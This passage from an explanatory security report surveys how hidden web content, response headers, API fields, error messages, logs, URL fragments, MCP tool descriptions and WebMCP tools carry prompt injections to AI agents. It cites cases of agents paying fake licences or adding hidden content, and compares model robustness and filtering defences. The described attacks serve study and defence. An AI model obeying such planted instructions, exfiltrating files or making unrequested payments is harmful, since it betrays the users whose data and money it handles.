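The documentation sites are harder to judge. A model's memory of a software library may well be out of date, so an instruction to trust the page could lead to a better answer. But an attacker could use the same instruction to get a model to accept false documentation. An llms.txt file that tells models to recommend the company's own products is advertising, but journalists and competitors can read it because it is public. It misleads users mainly when an agent presents the company's preference as its own judgement. *Agent-Targeted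 Cloaking on the Web* therefore suggests that AI search services report what a site has asked of them.

TIME's advertisements fall in between. They carry a label that no rule required, and nobody has shown that the bank's claims are false. But the label is written for the model, and a reader who visits the page to check an answer won't find the advertisement. Lane calls this textbook cloaking. Perplexity, which licenses TIME's content, called the advertisements deceptive, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). They do seem deceptive whenever the bank's copy influences an answer and the user doesn't see the label. TIME could remove most of the objection by showing people the same advertisements.

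### What PARALLAX could have missed

Finding four sites out of 4,705 is good evidence that popular sites rarely write secret text for agents, but much weaker evidence about attackers. If one site in 10,000 cloaked its pages maliciously, a random sample of 4,705 would have about a 62% chance of containing none (0.9999^4705). The sample also wasn't random, and a hostile site is unlikely to be among the most popular.

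Attackers can also cloak selectively, in ways the researchers' tests could have missed. The researchers could not send requests from a vendor's addresses, so a site that cloaks only for verified agents would have shown them nothing unusual, except perhaps in the few hundred pages they opened with Anthropic's fetcher. The "browser" in each comparison was also automated and had the same connection fingerprint as the supposed agent, so a site that recognises agents by fingerprint or behaviour rather than by name would probably have sent both the same page.

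The measurements cover one week in October 2026. PARALLAX compares only text, so it would miss a swapped image. It also skipped login, search and shopping-cart pages, so its results would not include a shop that quotes agents a higher price at checkout. Nor would they include an attacker who sends a single agent to an address that nobody else has reason to open.

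## Other things agents read: headers, data fields, error messages and tool descriptions

Agents also read response headers from servers, records from data endpoints, error messages from programs, and tool descriptions from tool servers. People rarely see any of these, even when nobody has tried to hide them. Someone who suspects hidden text or cloaking can open the page and compare it with the agent's account, but these sources have no ordinary page to open.

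### Response headers

A site's operator controls its response headers, though a hosting company or delivery network may add some of its own. The author of *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for agents. Andrews searched 217,097,223 responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl, for headers written for AI systems and found at least one on 7,959 sites. Most of these sites, 7,271, only pointed agents to another resource, usually an llms.txt file.

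Thirty sites attempted prompt injection, 24 of them in a header named X-AI. They didn't try to hide the text, since browsers don't display headers. Andrews classed 22 of the 30 as pranks. *Шутки кончились, пошли эксплойты* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the scan, describes some of the others. Two sites gave AI systems an invented score of 94% for a job candidate, and one asked the model to send its name to an outside address. A research trap called AgentPwn suggested a command that downloads and runs a software package, which an attacker could have replaced with a malicious one.

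Khodayari and colleagues found far more header injections, but they counted individual injections instead of sites and searched many more addresses, so the counts aren't directly comparable.

Headers can reach a model only if the harness passes them on, and many harnesses don't. According to Antipov, the command-line program curl includes them when an agent runs it with the `-i` option. An experimental fetching tool in Gemini CLI can pass them on when a request fails, and Playwright MCP, which lets agents control a browser, returns them when the agent inspects a network request. A tool that returns only the response body blocks this route.

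One agent can have some tools that drop headers and others that pass them to the model. Claude Code's 2025 web fetcher dropped headers, but it can also run shell commands, and the test headers reached the model when Andrews gave it everyday tasks such as checking whether a site was up. Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku all noticed the planted text and did not act on it.

The models obeyed in seven of nine runs when the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions. Antipov notes that each combination of model and prompt had only one run, so this is weak evidence of the true rate. The models were also arguably doing what the user had asked. But a user who writes "follow the setup instructions on this site" is thinking of the page, and the agent may apply the same permission to headers that the user can't see.

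Signals Corps rates the current threat from headers as low. That threat would also be hard to detect from header names alone. Another 1,709 sites had headers that matched the scan's AI keywords but were not written for AI systems, and a detector that checked only names would have wrongly flagged 910 of those sites.

The scan also found 139 sites that reported in a header whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. A site has to make the same check before it can cloak its pages from AI bots, though the check alone isn't cloaking.

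### Data fields that the page doesn't show

An endpoint built for programs often returns a whole database record and leaves the site's interface to pick out what to display. The fields that the interface leaves out are surplus data. Suppose a furniture shop's product page shows a desk's name, its price and whether it is in stock. The page gets these from an endpoint that returns ten fields:

```json
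{
  "name": "Oak desk, 140 cm",
  "price": 289.00,
  "in_stock": true,
  "sku": "OD-140-N",
  "warehouse_count": 3,
  "cost_price": 121.50,
  "minimum_price": 249.00,
  "supplier_email": "orders@supplier.example",
  "last_edited_by": "m.ortiz",
  "internal_note": "Drawer runners failing in this batch. Possible recall, do not tell customers yet."
}
```

Customers could find the other seven fields with the browser's developer tools, but very few would look. An agent that calls the endpoint receives all ten, and nothing in the record shows which three the shop meant to publish.

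OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security flaws, covers part of this problem in its 2023 list for APIs, under Broken Object Property Level Authorization (API3:2023). An API has this flaw if it checks whether a user may access a record but not whether the user may read or change each property in it. The category combines two from the 2019 list, excessive data exposure (reading) and mass assignment (changing).

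Not all surplus data falls under API3. The shop loses nothing if customers learn the stock code, but it presumably never meant them to have the cost price, the minimum price or the note. Leaving those fields off the page hid them from shoppers but didn't restrict access to them.

This data can leak without an attack. If the shop's own support agent uses the endpoint and a customer asks for a discount, the agent might reply that the shop will accept 249. A shopper's agent could also mention the possible recall in a public review that the user asked it to write.

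An agent can also rely on surplus data when it shouldn't. A shopper's agent might reject the desk because of the note about its drawer runners. The user then opens the page, sees nothing wrong with the desk and can't tell why the agent rejected it. The note may be months out of date, since staff have little reason to maintain text that customers never see. The warehouse count could include desks already promised to other customers. But the note might also be true, in which case the shopper benefits from the agent having read it.

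Mass assignment, where an endpoint accepts every field it is sent, becomes a problem when agents edit records. An agent correcting the name of a desk may send back the whole record with only the name changed, which could undo a price change that a colleague made a minute earlier.

Outsiders can often write in some data fields. Suppliers may provide product descriptions, and customers fill in delivery instructions and company names. If an attacker puts instructions for an agent in one of these fields, they may reach an agent that reads the full record, even if no employee ever looks at that field.

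### Error messages, console output and logs

When a request fails, a person often sees a short apology, while an agent may receive the full error, including file paths, technical details and part of the original request. Harnesses pass errors to the model because it can often use them to correct the request and try again.

Error messages are a promising place for an injection because the model should normally follow them. A message about a missing date looks much like one about a missing user password, so the agent has to judge whether the site has a legitimate reason to ask for the missing item.

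The site's operator or the makers of its software write most error messages, but outsiders can add text to those that repeat the request. If a search endpoint replies "no results for" followed by the search terms, anyone can add text to that message by putting it in the search terms of a link and getting an agent to open the link. Some operators already expect agents to read their errors, and one site in Andrews's sample uses its error pages to warn hacking agents away.

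The browser's console is a panel for developers that most visitors never open. Programming agents may read it when they test or debug a site. Any script on the page can write to it, including one from an advertising network or an analytics company.

An attacker can plant text in server logs without having a website. A web server typically records the address each visitor requests and the User-Agent header, and the visitor chooses both. A stranger can therefore write a sentence into a company's log with a single request, even for a page that doesn't exist. An agent may then read that sentence when an employee asks it to find out why the site is slow. Web crawls can't show how common this is, because logs are private. But an agent that investigates server problems may well have permission to run commands on the server, which makes it a more valuable target than one that summarises articles.

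### URL fragments and code comments

A fragment is the part of a web address after the # sign. Browsers typically use it to jump to a place on the page and don't send it to the server, so the site's operator has no record of it. Whoever writes the link chooses the fragment. The user can see it in the address bar, but part of a long one may be out of view. The fragment reaches the model if the harness includes the full address with the page.

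Cato Networks, a security company, demonstrated this in *HashJack* (2025) against the AI assistants in Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge and Google Chrome. The attacker put instructions in links to genuine, unaltered websites, so inspecting the page or server would have found nothing wrong. Andrews notes that Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, lists fragments among ten ways of delivering injections on live pages. Unit 42's report opens with a message asking AI readers not to follow the commands it reproduces.

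Anyone with an account can usually comment on public projects on code-hosting sites such as GitHub. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments in these posts, but software that requests the original text receives them. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* (2025) used a hidden comment in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak private source code. GitHub later blocked the route the leak used.

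Anyone who opens a file can see the comments in its code, but an automated reviewer may be the only one to read them. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a script for tunnelling internet traffic that someone tried to run on Cloudflare's Workers platform. The script contained thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, assuring AI code reviewers that the program was legitimate. So much repetition would make most human reviewers suspicious, which suggests that the script's author didn't expect a person to review it.

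### Tool poisoning in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, such as a calendar or a database. The harness requests a list of the tools a server offers. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), each entry has a name, a description and a schema that defines the tool's inputs. The description can be any text of any length, and agent frameworks copy it word for word into the model's context window. The user may see only the tool's name.

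Tool poisoning means putting instructions for the model in a tool's description. Suppose a user installs a tool that converts miles to kilometres. Its description covers the conversion but also includes an instruction to copy a private file into an extra input called "context". When the user asks for a conversion, the tool returns the right answer, but the model also sends the file to the owner of the tool's server.

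The poisoned converter can cause harm even if the agent never uses it. The model receives the descriptions of all its tools together, so the converter's description could include an instruction to add a hidden recipient whenever the model uses a separate email tool. Removing the converter's permissions wouldn't prevent this, because the email tool sends the message.

An MCP server can influence the model at three stages. The model reads a tool's description while it plans, the input schema while it fills in the inputs, and the response after the tool runs. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* found that the frameworks validated none of this text.

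*MCP-ITP* (2026) credits Beurer-Kellner and Fischer with first showing how serious tool poisoning could be. It also reports that older injection methods succeed much less often in tool descriptions than in tool results. An attacker therefore can't simply reuse text that works on a web page.

*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) tested four kinds of tool-description attack on seven MCP clients, the programs that connect a model to MCP servers. Attackers could use malicious descriptions to steal credentials, monitor users and send them to phishing sites. The same malicious server can be much more dangerous in one client than in another. Claude Desktop had strong guardrails, while Cursor was highly susceptible to several of the attacks, including hidden inputs and descriptions that interfered with other tools.

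Tool results can also contain advertising. On 24 November, a Reddit user posted the raw text of a result from Notion's MCP server. *Ads in MCP Tool Results* (yahhi, 2026) then took up the subject and examined what six programming agents pass on to their users. As with TIME's advertisements, a label in the tool result helps the user only if the agent repeats it.

### WebMCP

WebMCP applies the same idea to ordinary web pages. A page can offer its functions as tools, which an agent in the browser calls instead of finding buttons in the HTML and clicking them. *Building an open Agentic Internet* (Galilee, Papper and Galloni) gives the example of a to-do list, where the agent sends the text of a new item to a tool called `add-todo` and the page's own code adds it to the list.

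WebMCP is a proposal from a W3C community group and is still experimental. On 26 November 2026, Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP API updates* listed it as an origin trial, a temporary public test for sites that sign up. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP*, dated 2 December 2026, describes a similar trial for Edge 159 and later. In early November, the unofficial guide *WebMCP* listed ChatGPT's desktop app as supporting the proposal, while Firefox and Safari had not yet taken a position.

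A WebMCP tool's description and its reply go to the agent without appearing on the page, so a dishonest shop could display one price and have its tool return another. Microsoft presents visibility as one of WebMCP's benefits because a tool can update the page while the user watches, but the user sees only the tool's effects. In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, Huang (2025), who works at Microsoft, identified both descriptions and replies as routes for prompt injection and pointed out that an agent may have the user's identity, browsing history and even payment information.

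WebMCP requires each page to register its own tools, which have no more access than the page's other code. By default, an embedded frame from another site can't register any. But a script that the page loads directly from an advertiser runs as part of the page, so this rule doesn't stop it from registering tools.

Such a script could attack without writing any instructions. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) describes attacks that change which tools the agent sees, for example by removing a genuine tool during a task and registering a malicious one in its place. The agent then calls the malicious tool, mistaking it for the shop's checkout. Other attacks disguise a malicious tool by changing its name, description, input schema or labels.

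*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) proposes that the browser keep a protected record of who registered each tool. This record cut the success rate of attacks that removed or overwrote tools from 100% to 0%. It can't help when a tool's rightful owner is the attacker, so the design also uses a separate model, with no tools of its own, to check descriptions and replies for injections. Honest pages also replace their tools as the user moves around, so an agent can't treat every change as an attack. Chrome 160 lets a page ask agents to wait up to 10 seconds while it finishes registering its tools.

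Chrome for Developers (2026) published guidance in June on making WebMCP tools secure and updated it in September. As Search Engine Journal explains, a site can attach the label `untrustedContentHint` to a tool that returns material from users or other outside sources. The agent should treat that tool's output with extra suspicion. Chrome also advises agents to assume that a tool can change something unless it is labeled read-only.

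In separate advice for people who build agents, Chrome for Developers (2026) suggests encoding tool replies in Base64 and telling the model to decode them for inspection only. The encoding distinguishes the reply from the user's request, but the model still has to follow that instruction. Chrome for Developers also recommends using classifiers to check text for injections before it reaches the agent.

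The labels are useful on honest sites. A shop that marks its review tool as untrusted helps protect agents from malicious reviews. But a hostile site writes its own labels, and *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* includes the read-only label among the fields attackers can exploit. If an agent skips confirmation for any tool labeled read-only, an attacker can avoid confirmation by adding that label.

### Traces left by other agents

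Agents also write to the web, sometimes just by searching it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a case involving BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Some shopping sites turn a visitor's search into a permanent page, with the search terms in its address and title, even when no product matches. Agents working on the benchmark left their searches on such pages, and later agents found them. One worked out that earlier agents had been trying to solve the same puzzle.

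The sites presumably create these pages to attract visitors from search engines, not to mislead agents. But an agent that finds its theory on another site may take this as independent support, when the text is only an earlier agent's guess. The searches can also expose private information. If a user asks about a medical condition or a company they hope to buy, the agent's search terms could end up on a public page. An attacker could also put an instruction on a well-known shop's website by typing it into the site's search box.

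The table lists who is likely to have written each kind of material and how much of it people usually see.

| Source | Likely author | Usual human visibility | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response header | Site operator or its network provider | None in normal browsing | Instructions, if the harness passes headers on |
| API record | Site staff, suppliers or customers | Only the fields that the interface displays | Leaked or outdated internal data |
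| Error message | Site operator, or whoever wrote the request it repeats | Often a shortened version | A harmful request that looks like a correction |
| Console output | Any script on the page | Developers only | Instructions to a programming agent |
| Server log | Anyone who sends a request | Technical staff, occasionally | Instructions to an agent that can run commands |
| URL fragment | Whoever wrote the link | Partly visible in the address bar | Instructions attached to a genuine page |
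| Code-hosting comment | Anyone with an account | Visible, except for HTML comments | Leaked private code or a misled reviewer |
| MCP tool description | Operator of the MCP server | Often just the tool's name | Stolen data or misuse of other tools |
| MCP tool result | Operator of the MCP server, or its sources | Usually only the agent's summary | Instructions or unlabelled advertising |
| WebMCP tool | The page or a script it loads | Effects on the page, but not the description | Substituted tools and false labels |
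| Page generated from a search | Earlier agents or anyone else who searched | Public, but rarely visited | False confirmation and exposed searches |

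## How reading hidden content leads to harmful actions

Planted text can harm a user only after four things have happened:

1. The text reaches the model.
2. The model gives it weight, whether as an instruction, a fact or part of the task.
3. The agent acts on it.
4. The action does harm.

The invoice fraud that Sublime Security found would have failed if the harness had dropped the hidden instruction, the model had recognised the attack, the agent had lacked permission to forward mail, or the accounts department had refused to pay.

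An answer to the user counts as an action here, because the user may rely on it. An agent that can't send email or spend money can still do harm by recommending a fake website.

The probability that one piece of planted text does harm is a product of four factors:

P(harm) = P(reaches the model) × P(given weight, if it reaches the model) × P(agent acts, if given weight) × P(harm, if the agent acts)

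If each factor were 50%, the result would be about 6%. A developer can prevent the harm by bringing any one factor to zero. Filtering lowers the first factor, training lowers the second, and restrictions on the agent's actions, covered below, lower the last two. Most studies measure only one or two of the factors. A web crawl counts planted texts without showing whether any agent read them. Li and colleagues' decoy button did nothing when an agent pressed it, so their result doesn't go beyond the third step.

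### Why models can't reliably separate instructions from data

Database programmers have dealt with a similar problem. In SQL injection, a visitor types part of a database command into a form, such as a search box. A poorly written program pastes the visitor's words into its own command, and the database runs the result. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with gaps and supplies the visitor's words separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gaps, so the visitor's words can't change what the command means.

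An agent's harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched page into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins and who supplied it, but the model processes them together with the page. Text from the page can therefore influence anything the model writes afterwards. If a model treats the page only as information, it does so because training made that response likely. Nothing in the software prevents it from following instructions in the page instead.

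A strict boundary would also interfere with ordinary work, because users often want agents to follow instructions in untrusted content. For example, an agent installing a program has to follow the steps in the program's documentation. Whether the agent should obey such text depends on what the user wanted, which the model has to infer.

Some developers don't expect a complete solution to prompt injection. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of technical problem that can be solved once and left. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

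### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions from more trusted sources, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions usually rank first, the user's second, and text from tools and web pages last. This last group should have no authority of its own. The training examples contain conflicts, such as a user asking for a summary when a web page contains an instruction to write a poem instead, and the training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked instruction.

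OpenAI's recent models resist most attacks on the instruction hierarchy, but they resist direct attacks better than indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. If the tests were comparable, direct failures fell by four-fifths, to 0.01%, but indirect failures fell by only about a quarter, to 2.87%. One likely reason is that a model has to use what it reads on a page to do its job, so it can't learn to ignore all of it.

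The ranking also helps only when instructions conflict. A false statement about a product doesn't tell the model to do anything, so the ranking doesn't apply. An extra item on a list may fit the user's request, so it may not create a conflict.

### Obeying, believing and widening the task

Planted text can therefore affect an agent in three ways. The agent may follow a planted command, as Comet did with the instructions behind a Reddit spoiler tag. It may treat a false claim as true, as Atlas did when it repeated SPLX's accusations against the fictional designer. Or it may do the kind of work the user asked for, but more of it than the user knows about.

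*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) demonstrates this last effect with an algebra quiz. Howard made two PDFs that looked identical on the page, each with five numbered problems and an optional challenge. The second also had hidden material in its text layer, the machine-readable text that software extracts from a PDF. Howard gave each file to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in separate sessions and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

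The hidden material included instructions for AI systems to identify their provider and version, produce a cryptographic signature and repeat a line from *The Shining*. Neither assistant visibly did any of these things. But the text layer also contained a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0, which looked like the others. Both assistants factored it into (t − 3)(t − 8) = 0 and gave the correct roots, 3 and 8. With the unaltered file, neither added a sixth problem.

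Codex even wrote on its answer sheet that it was treating embedded notes to AI as document content, not as instructions. It did so with the odd requests, which looked like instructions to a machine. But the policy didn't exclude the sixth problem, because it looked like part of the quiz.

Howard ran each assistant once on each file, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. The case is also mild, because both assistants mentioned that the problem was missing from the printed page, and a user who asks for a "complete" answer sheet might want it included. The same behaviour would do more harm if a user asked an agent to pay every invoice in a document and the text layer contained one that nobody could see. A check for suspicious commands might miss that payment, because it is the kind the user requested.

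It can be just as hard to detect when an agent believes false content. Zhang and colleagues' false posts on the copy of Moltbook contained no instructions, yet they changed agents' answers in later sessions. A tester who counts only obeyed commands would record both the posts and Howard's sixth problem as failed attacks.

### What attackers have tried on the public web

In April 2026, Google described a search for prompt injections across several editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Google searched for common phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were educational material about prompt injection, as in Khodayari and colleagues' later study.

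Most of the real injections were pranks, guidance for summaries, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that streams endless text. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several commands that would delete the user's files if an agent ran them. It thought these commands were unlikely to succeed and that most came from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking.

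Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no counts, so the rise could represent a handful of pages. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because agents can now do more and attackers can automate their work.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published a month earlier, has a more alarmed tone and describes attackers as actively weaponising the technique. Its best example is a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. The page contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement, using methods that ranged from transparent text to encoded instructions that a script decoded after a delay. The page's creator had numbered the methods in the code, presumably expecting some to fail. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working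 against a deployed ad reviewer.

Other pages were written to make agents buy a subscription, recommend a fake betting site or delete a database. Unit 42 grades these pages by what their authors seemed to want, because it has little information about which ones work. It therefore rates the database command "critical", its highest level, though Google would probably have considered a similar command a prank. Unit 42 and Google disagree less about the evidence than the tone of their reports suggests.

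### A fake software licence and a fake finance site

The clearest commercial attempts appear in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in mid-2026. In the first campaign, a website posed as the documentation for a Python library and used keywords to rank higher in search results. Hidden text told agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence by card or with cryptocurrency. Buyers who paid in cryptocurrency got a fake key, so an agent might have reported the problem as solved.

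The attackers put the payment instruction in a JSON-LD block, which the fetchers that Chen and colleagues tested appear to delete, and in ordinary text positioned off the screen, which many harnesses would pass on. The site also showed the same payment options to human visitors, so the scam didn't depend on agents.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The purchase seemed to be part of the job, which may be why models that would have refused a blunter command went through with it.

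The second campaign imitated DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text contained instructions to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler's agent could compare it with the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent had other web sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the agent had only the fake page. Checking the real site can therefore protect an agent from a false belief, but other sources may not be enough.

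Zscaler says that its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but the payments all took place in its sandbox, and it identifies no agent outside the sandbox that paid. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received real money, but in larger amounts than the site charged, and Zscaler suspects that it came from earlier scams. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-written summary, nevertheless states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses.

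### An experiment with real visitors

*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) tested whether visiting software would obey instructions hidden in web pages. For 11 days in April 2026, pages on Martin Monperrus's website contained one of three instructions in white one-pixel text. Each told the reader to open a logging address and supply the agent's own name and a code that identified the instruction. The log recorded 48 outside requests. Eleven included the code, but none of those also included a real name.

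The write-up counts the 11 as partial confirmations and credits GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, with executing all three instructions. But GPTBot left the name blank or sent its placeholder unchanged, so a simpler explanation is that it only collected the link from the page and opened it. The write-up draws this conclusion about another crawler, Bytespider, which requested the address with stray punctuation from the surrounding text still attached. One request from Baidu's crawler did give a name, "claude", but without the code.

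The experiment is therefore weak evidence that any model obeyed the hidden text, and it mostly recorded crawlers rather than agents working for a user. It ended when someone reported the text to the hosting company as a policy violation.

Google, Unit 42 and Zscaler identify no victims, but a scan of websites would rarely reveal one. The site's owner sees the page request and perhaps a payment, while the evidence of what the agent did is in the private logs of whoever ran it. Cross cites an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection, which suggests that some companies have lost money. But prompt injection covers much more than hidden text on web pages, including attacks that someone types directly into a model.

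### How well current models resist

Much of the text these searches found is crude, and good models usually ignore it. Of the 26 models Zscaler tested, 22 did not pay for the licence. Closed-source models also followed very few of the real injections in Khodayari and colleagues' test, though models complied more often when given plain text than when given HTML.

Anthropic's published tests are more demanding because the attacker can try repeatedly. The first three rows below come from tests that VentureBeat reported in February 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a graphical interface with extended thinking. The rest come from a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, reported by The Decoder.

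| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The two tests aren't comparable, but in Gray Swan's test the success rate fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Smaller differences may mean little. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity, so the gap between 2.8% and 2.6% may just be noise.

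An agent's setting can affect its vulnerability more than the choice of model does. Attacks on Opus 4.6 often succeeded in a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. A developer who reads only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of giving the same model a browser.

Opus 5 also had an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Attackers don't choose their attacks at random, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20 (0.977^129 ≈ 0.05).

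OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has since moved on to Fable 5.2, and OpenAI to the models in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so the figures here are for slightly older models.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks tests a model against text written in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker revises the text based on the model's responses until it works. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

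Developers have since begun using adaptive attacks themselves. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write prompt injections and used them to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. A model should do well against the attacker it trained with, so this result alone doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would handle a different one. OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios and target models to see whether it could still attack effectively.

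Anthropic's tests suggest that adaptive attacks have become much harder in some settings. In coding tasks with 200 attempts at each scenario, the attack success rate was 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). Fable 5 is very robust if 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. But if it is the share of individual attempts that succeed, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries at one scenario has a 56% chance of getting through (1 − 0.9959^200).

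An attacker who plants text on a website usually can't see how an agent responded, which makes it harder to improve the attack. But they can pay for access to the same model, test instructions privately and publish only those that work. An instruction that makes the agent open a web address, like the one on Monperrus's pages, would also let the attacker know when it had succeeded.

### How a small success rate adds up over many pages

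An agent may read thousands of pages, and an attacker needs only one success. If an agent reads n pages that each contain an attack, and each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

GPT-6 Sol fails on 2.87% of indirect attacks. At that rate, if each attack is independent, an agent has a 25% chance of failing at least once after reading 10 pages that contain such attacks, 50% after 24 and 95% after 100.

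Most pages contain no attack, so an ordinary agent is much safer than this. Khodayari and colleagues found injections at about eight in every million addresses. An agent that reads 1,000 random pages a day would meet about three injections a year and have about an 8% chance of following one in that time. A company with 1,000 such agents could expect them to follow about 84 a year. Most of these would be harmless, since few of the injections found were attempts to steal or destroy anything. Crude injections would also probably succeed less often than OpenAI's test attacks. But agents don't visit random pages, and the first campaign Zscaler reported used search results to draw them in.

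The formula assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently, which is rarely true. Each attempt against Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% chance of success, so independent attempts would have reached a 78.6% success rate after about eight tries. The real attacks took 200, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack while almost every attack failed in others.

Whether agents fail independently doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it does change how they are distributed. Suppose that 100 agents running the same model each read a page with an attack that has a 2.87% chance of working. On average, 2.87 agents will follow the attack. If the failures are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one agent follows it, but almost no chance that all 100 do. If the pages contain identical text and the agents all respond to it in the same way, there is a 97% chance that no agent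 follows it and a 2.87% chance that they all do. Real attacks fall between these two cases, and they are closer to the second when many agents run the same model or many pages copy the same attack.

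## Giving the agent only what a person would see

Much planted text reaches the model because the harness passes on material that people don't see. The most direct remedy is to make what the agent sees match what a person sees. If the match were perfect, a user could check what an agent had read by opening the page.

### Saxton's page about bins

A small test in *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) shows how far ordinary text extraction falls short of this. Saxton, who runs a system of several agents at home, published a fake council page about bin collections on 15 September 2026. It listed collection days and prices (£52 a year, and £40 for a second bin). It also contained six instructions for AI assistants: write a file, run a command, create a task, email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell him that the subscription was free.

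Text extraction dropped two of the instructions, and the other four reached the model.

| Where Saxton put the instruction | Text extraction | A perfect visibility filter |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Dropped | Dropped |
| Alternative text of an image | Dropped | Dropped |
| Block under `display: none` | Kept | Dropped |
| White text on white | Kept | Dropped |
| One-pixel element hidden from screen readers | Kept | Dropped |
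| Visible note to AI assistants | Kept | Kept |

Saxton asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the right prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. He then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none.

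This was one page, and its instructions were blunt. Saxton also doesn't rely on the models to behave well. Once an agent has read a page, a program outside the model stops it from writing, sending or running anything, as described in the next section. Still, a perfect filter would have left the models one instruction to resist instead of four.

### Stripping markup and invisible characters

The filter that takes the least computation works on the response body, without a browser. The harness parses the HTML and removes comments, scripts, metadata, elements whose own markup hides them, and invisible characters. It has to keep some zero-width characters, since Persian spelling and many emoji depend on them.

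*The Invisible Attack*, a developer's post about OpenClaw, lists what this kind of filter can miss. OpenClaw's filter removed transparent text and text of size zero, but missed white text and text one pixel high. The post suggests extra rules for near-white colours, fonts of three pixels or less, and text that matches its background. These would help, but a rule against near-white text would also delete a white headline on a dark banner unless the filter knew the background colour. A page can also set its colours through variables, animations or rules that depend on the screen size, often in a separate stylesheet that a simple fetcher never downloads.

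Filters can also miss hidden text when it is short. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) tested PDF safety filters and found one that removed most hidden paragraphs but missed shorter fragments hidden by the same methods. An attacker could reverse the meaning of a visible sentence by hiding the word "not" in it.

### Extracting text after computing styles

Applying all of a page's CSS requires a browser, which loads the page, downloads the stylesheets and runs the scripts. The harness then goes through the DOM and, for each piece of text, reads from the browser the final values of properties such as display, opacity and font size. It keeps only the text that none of these values would hide.

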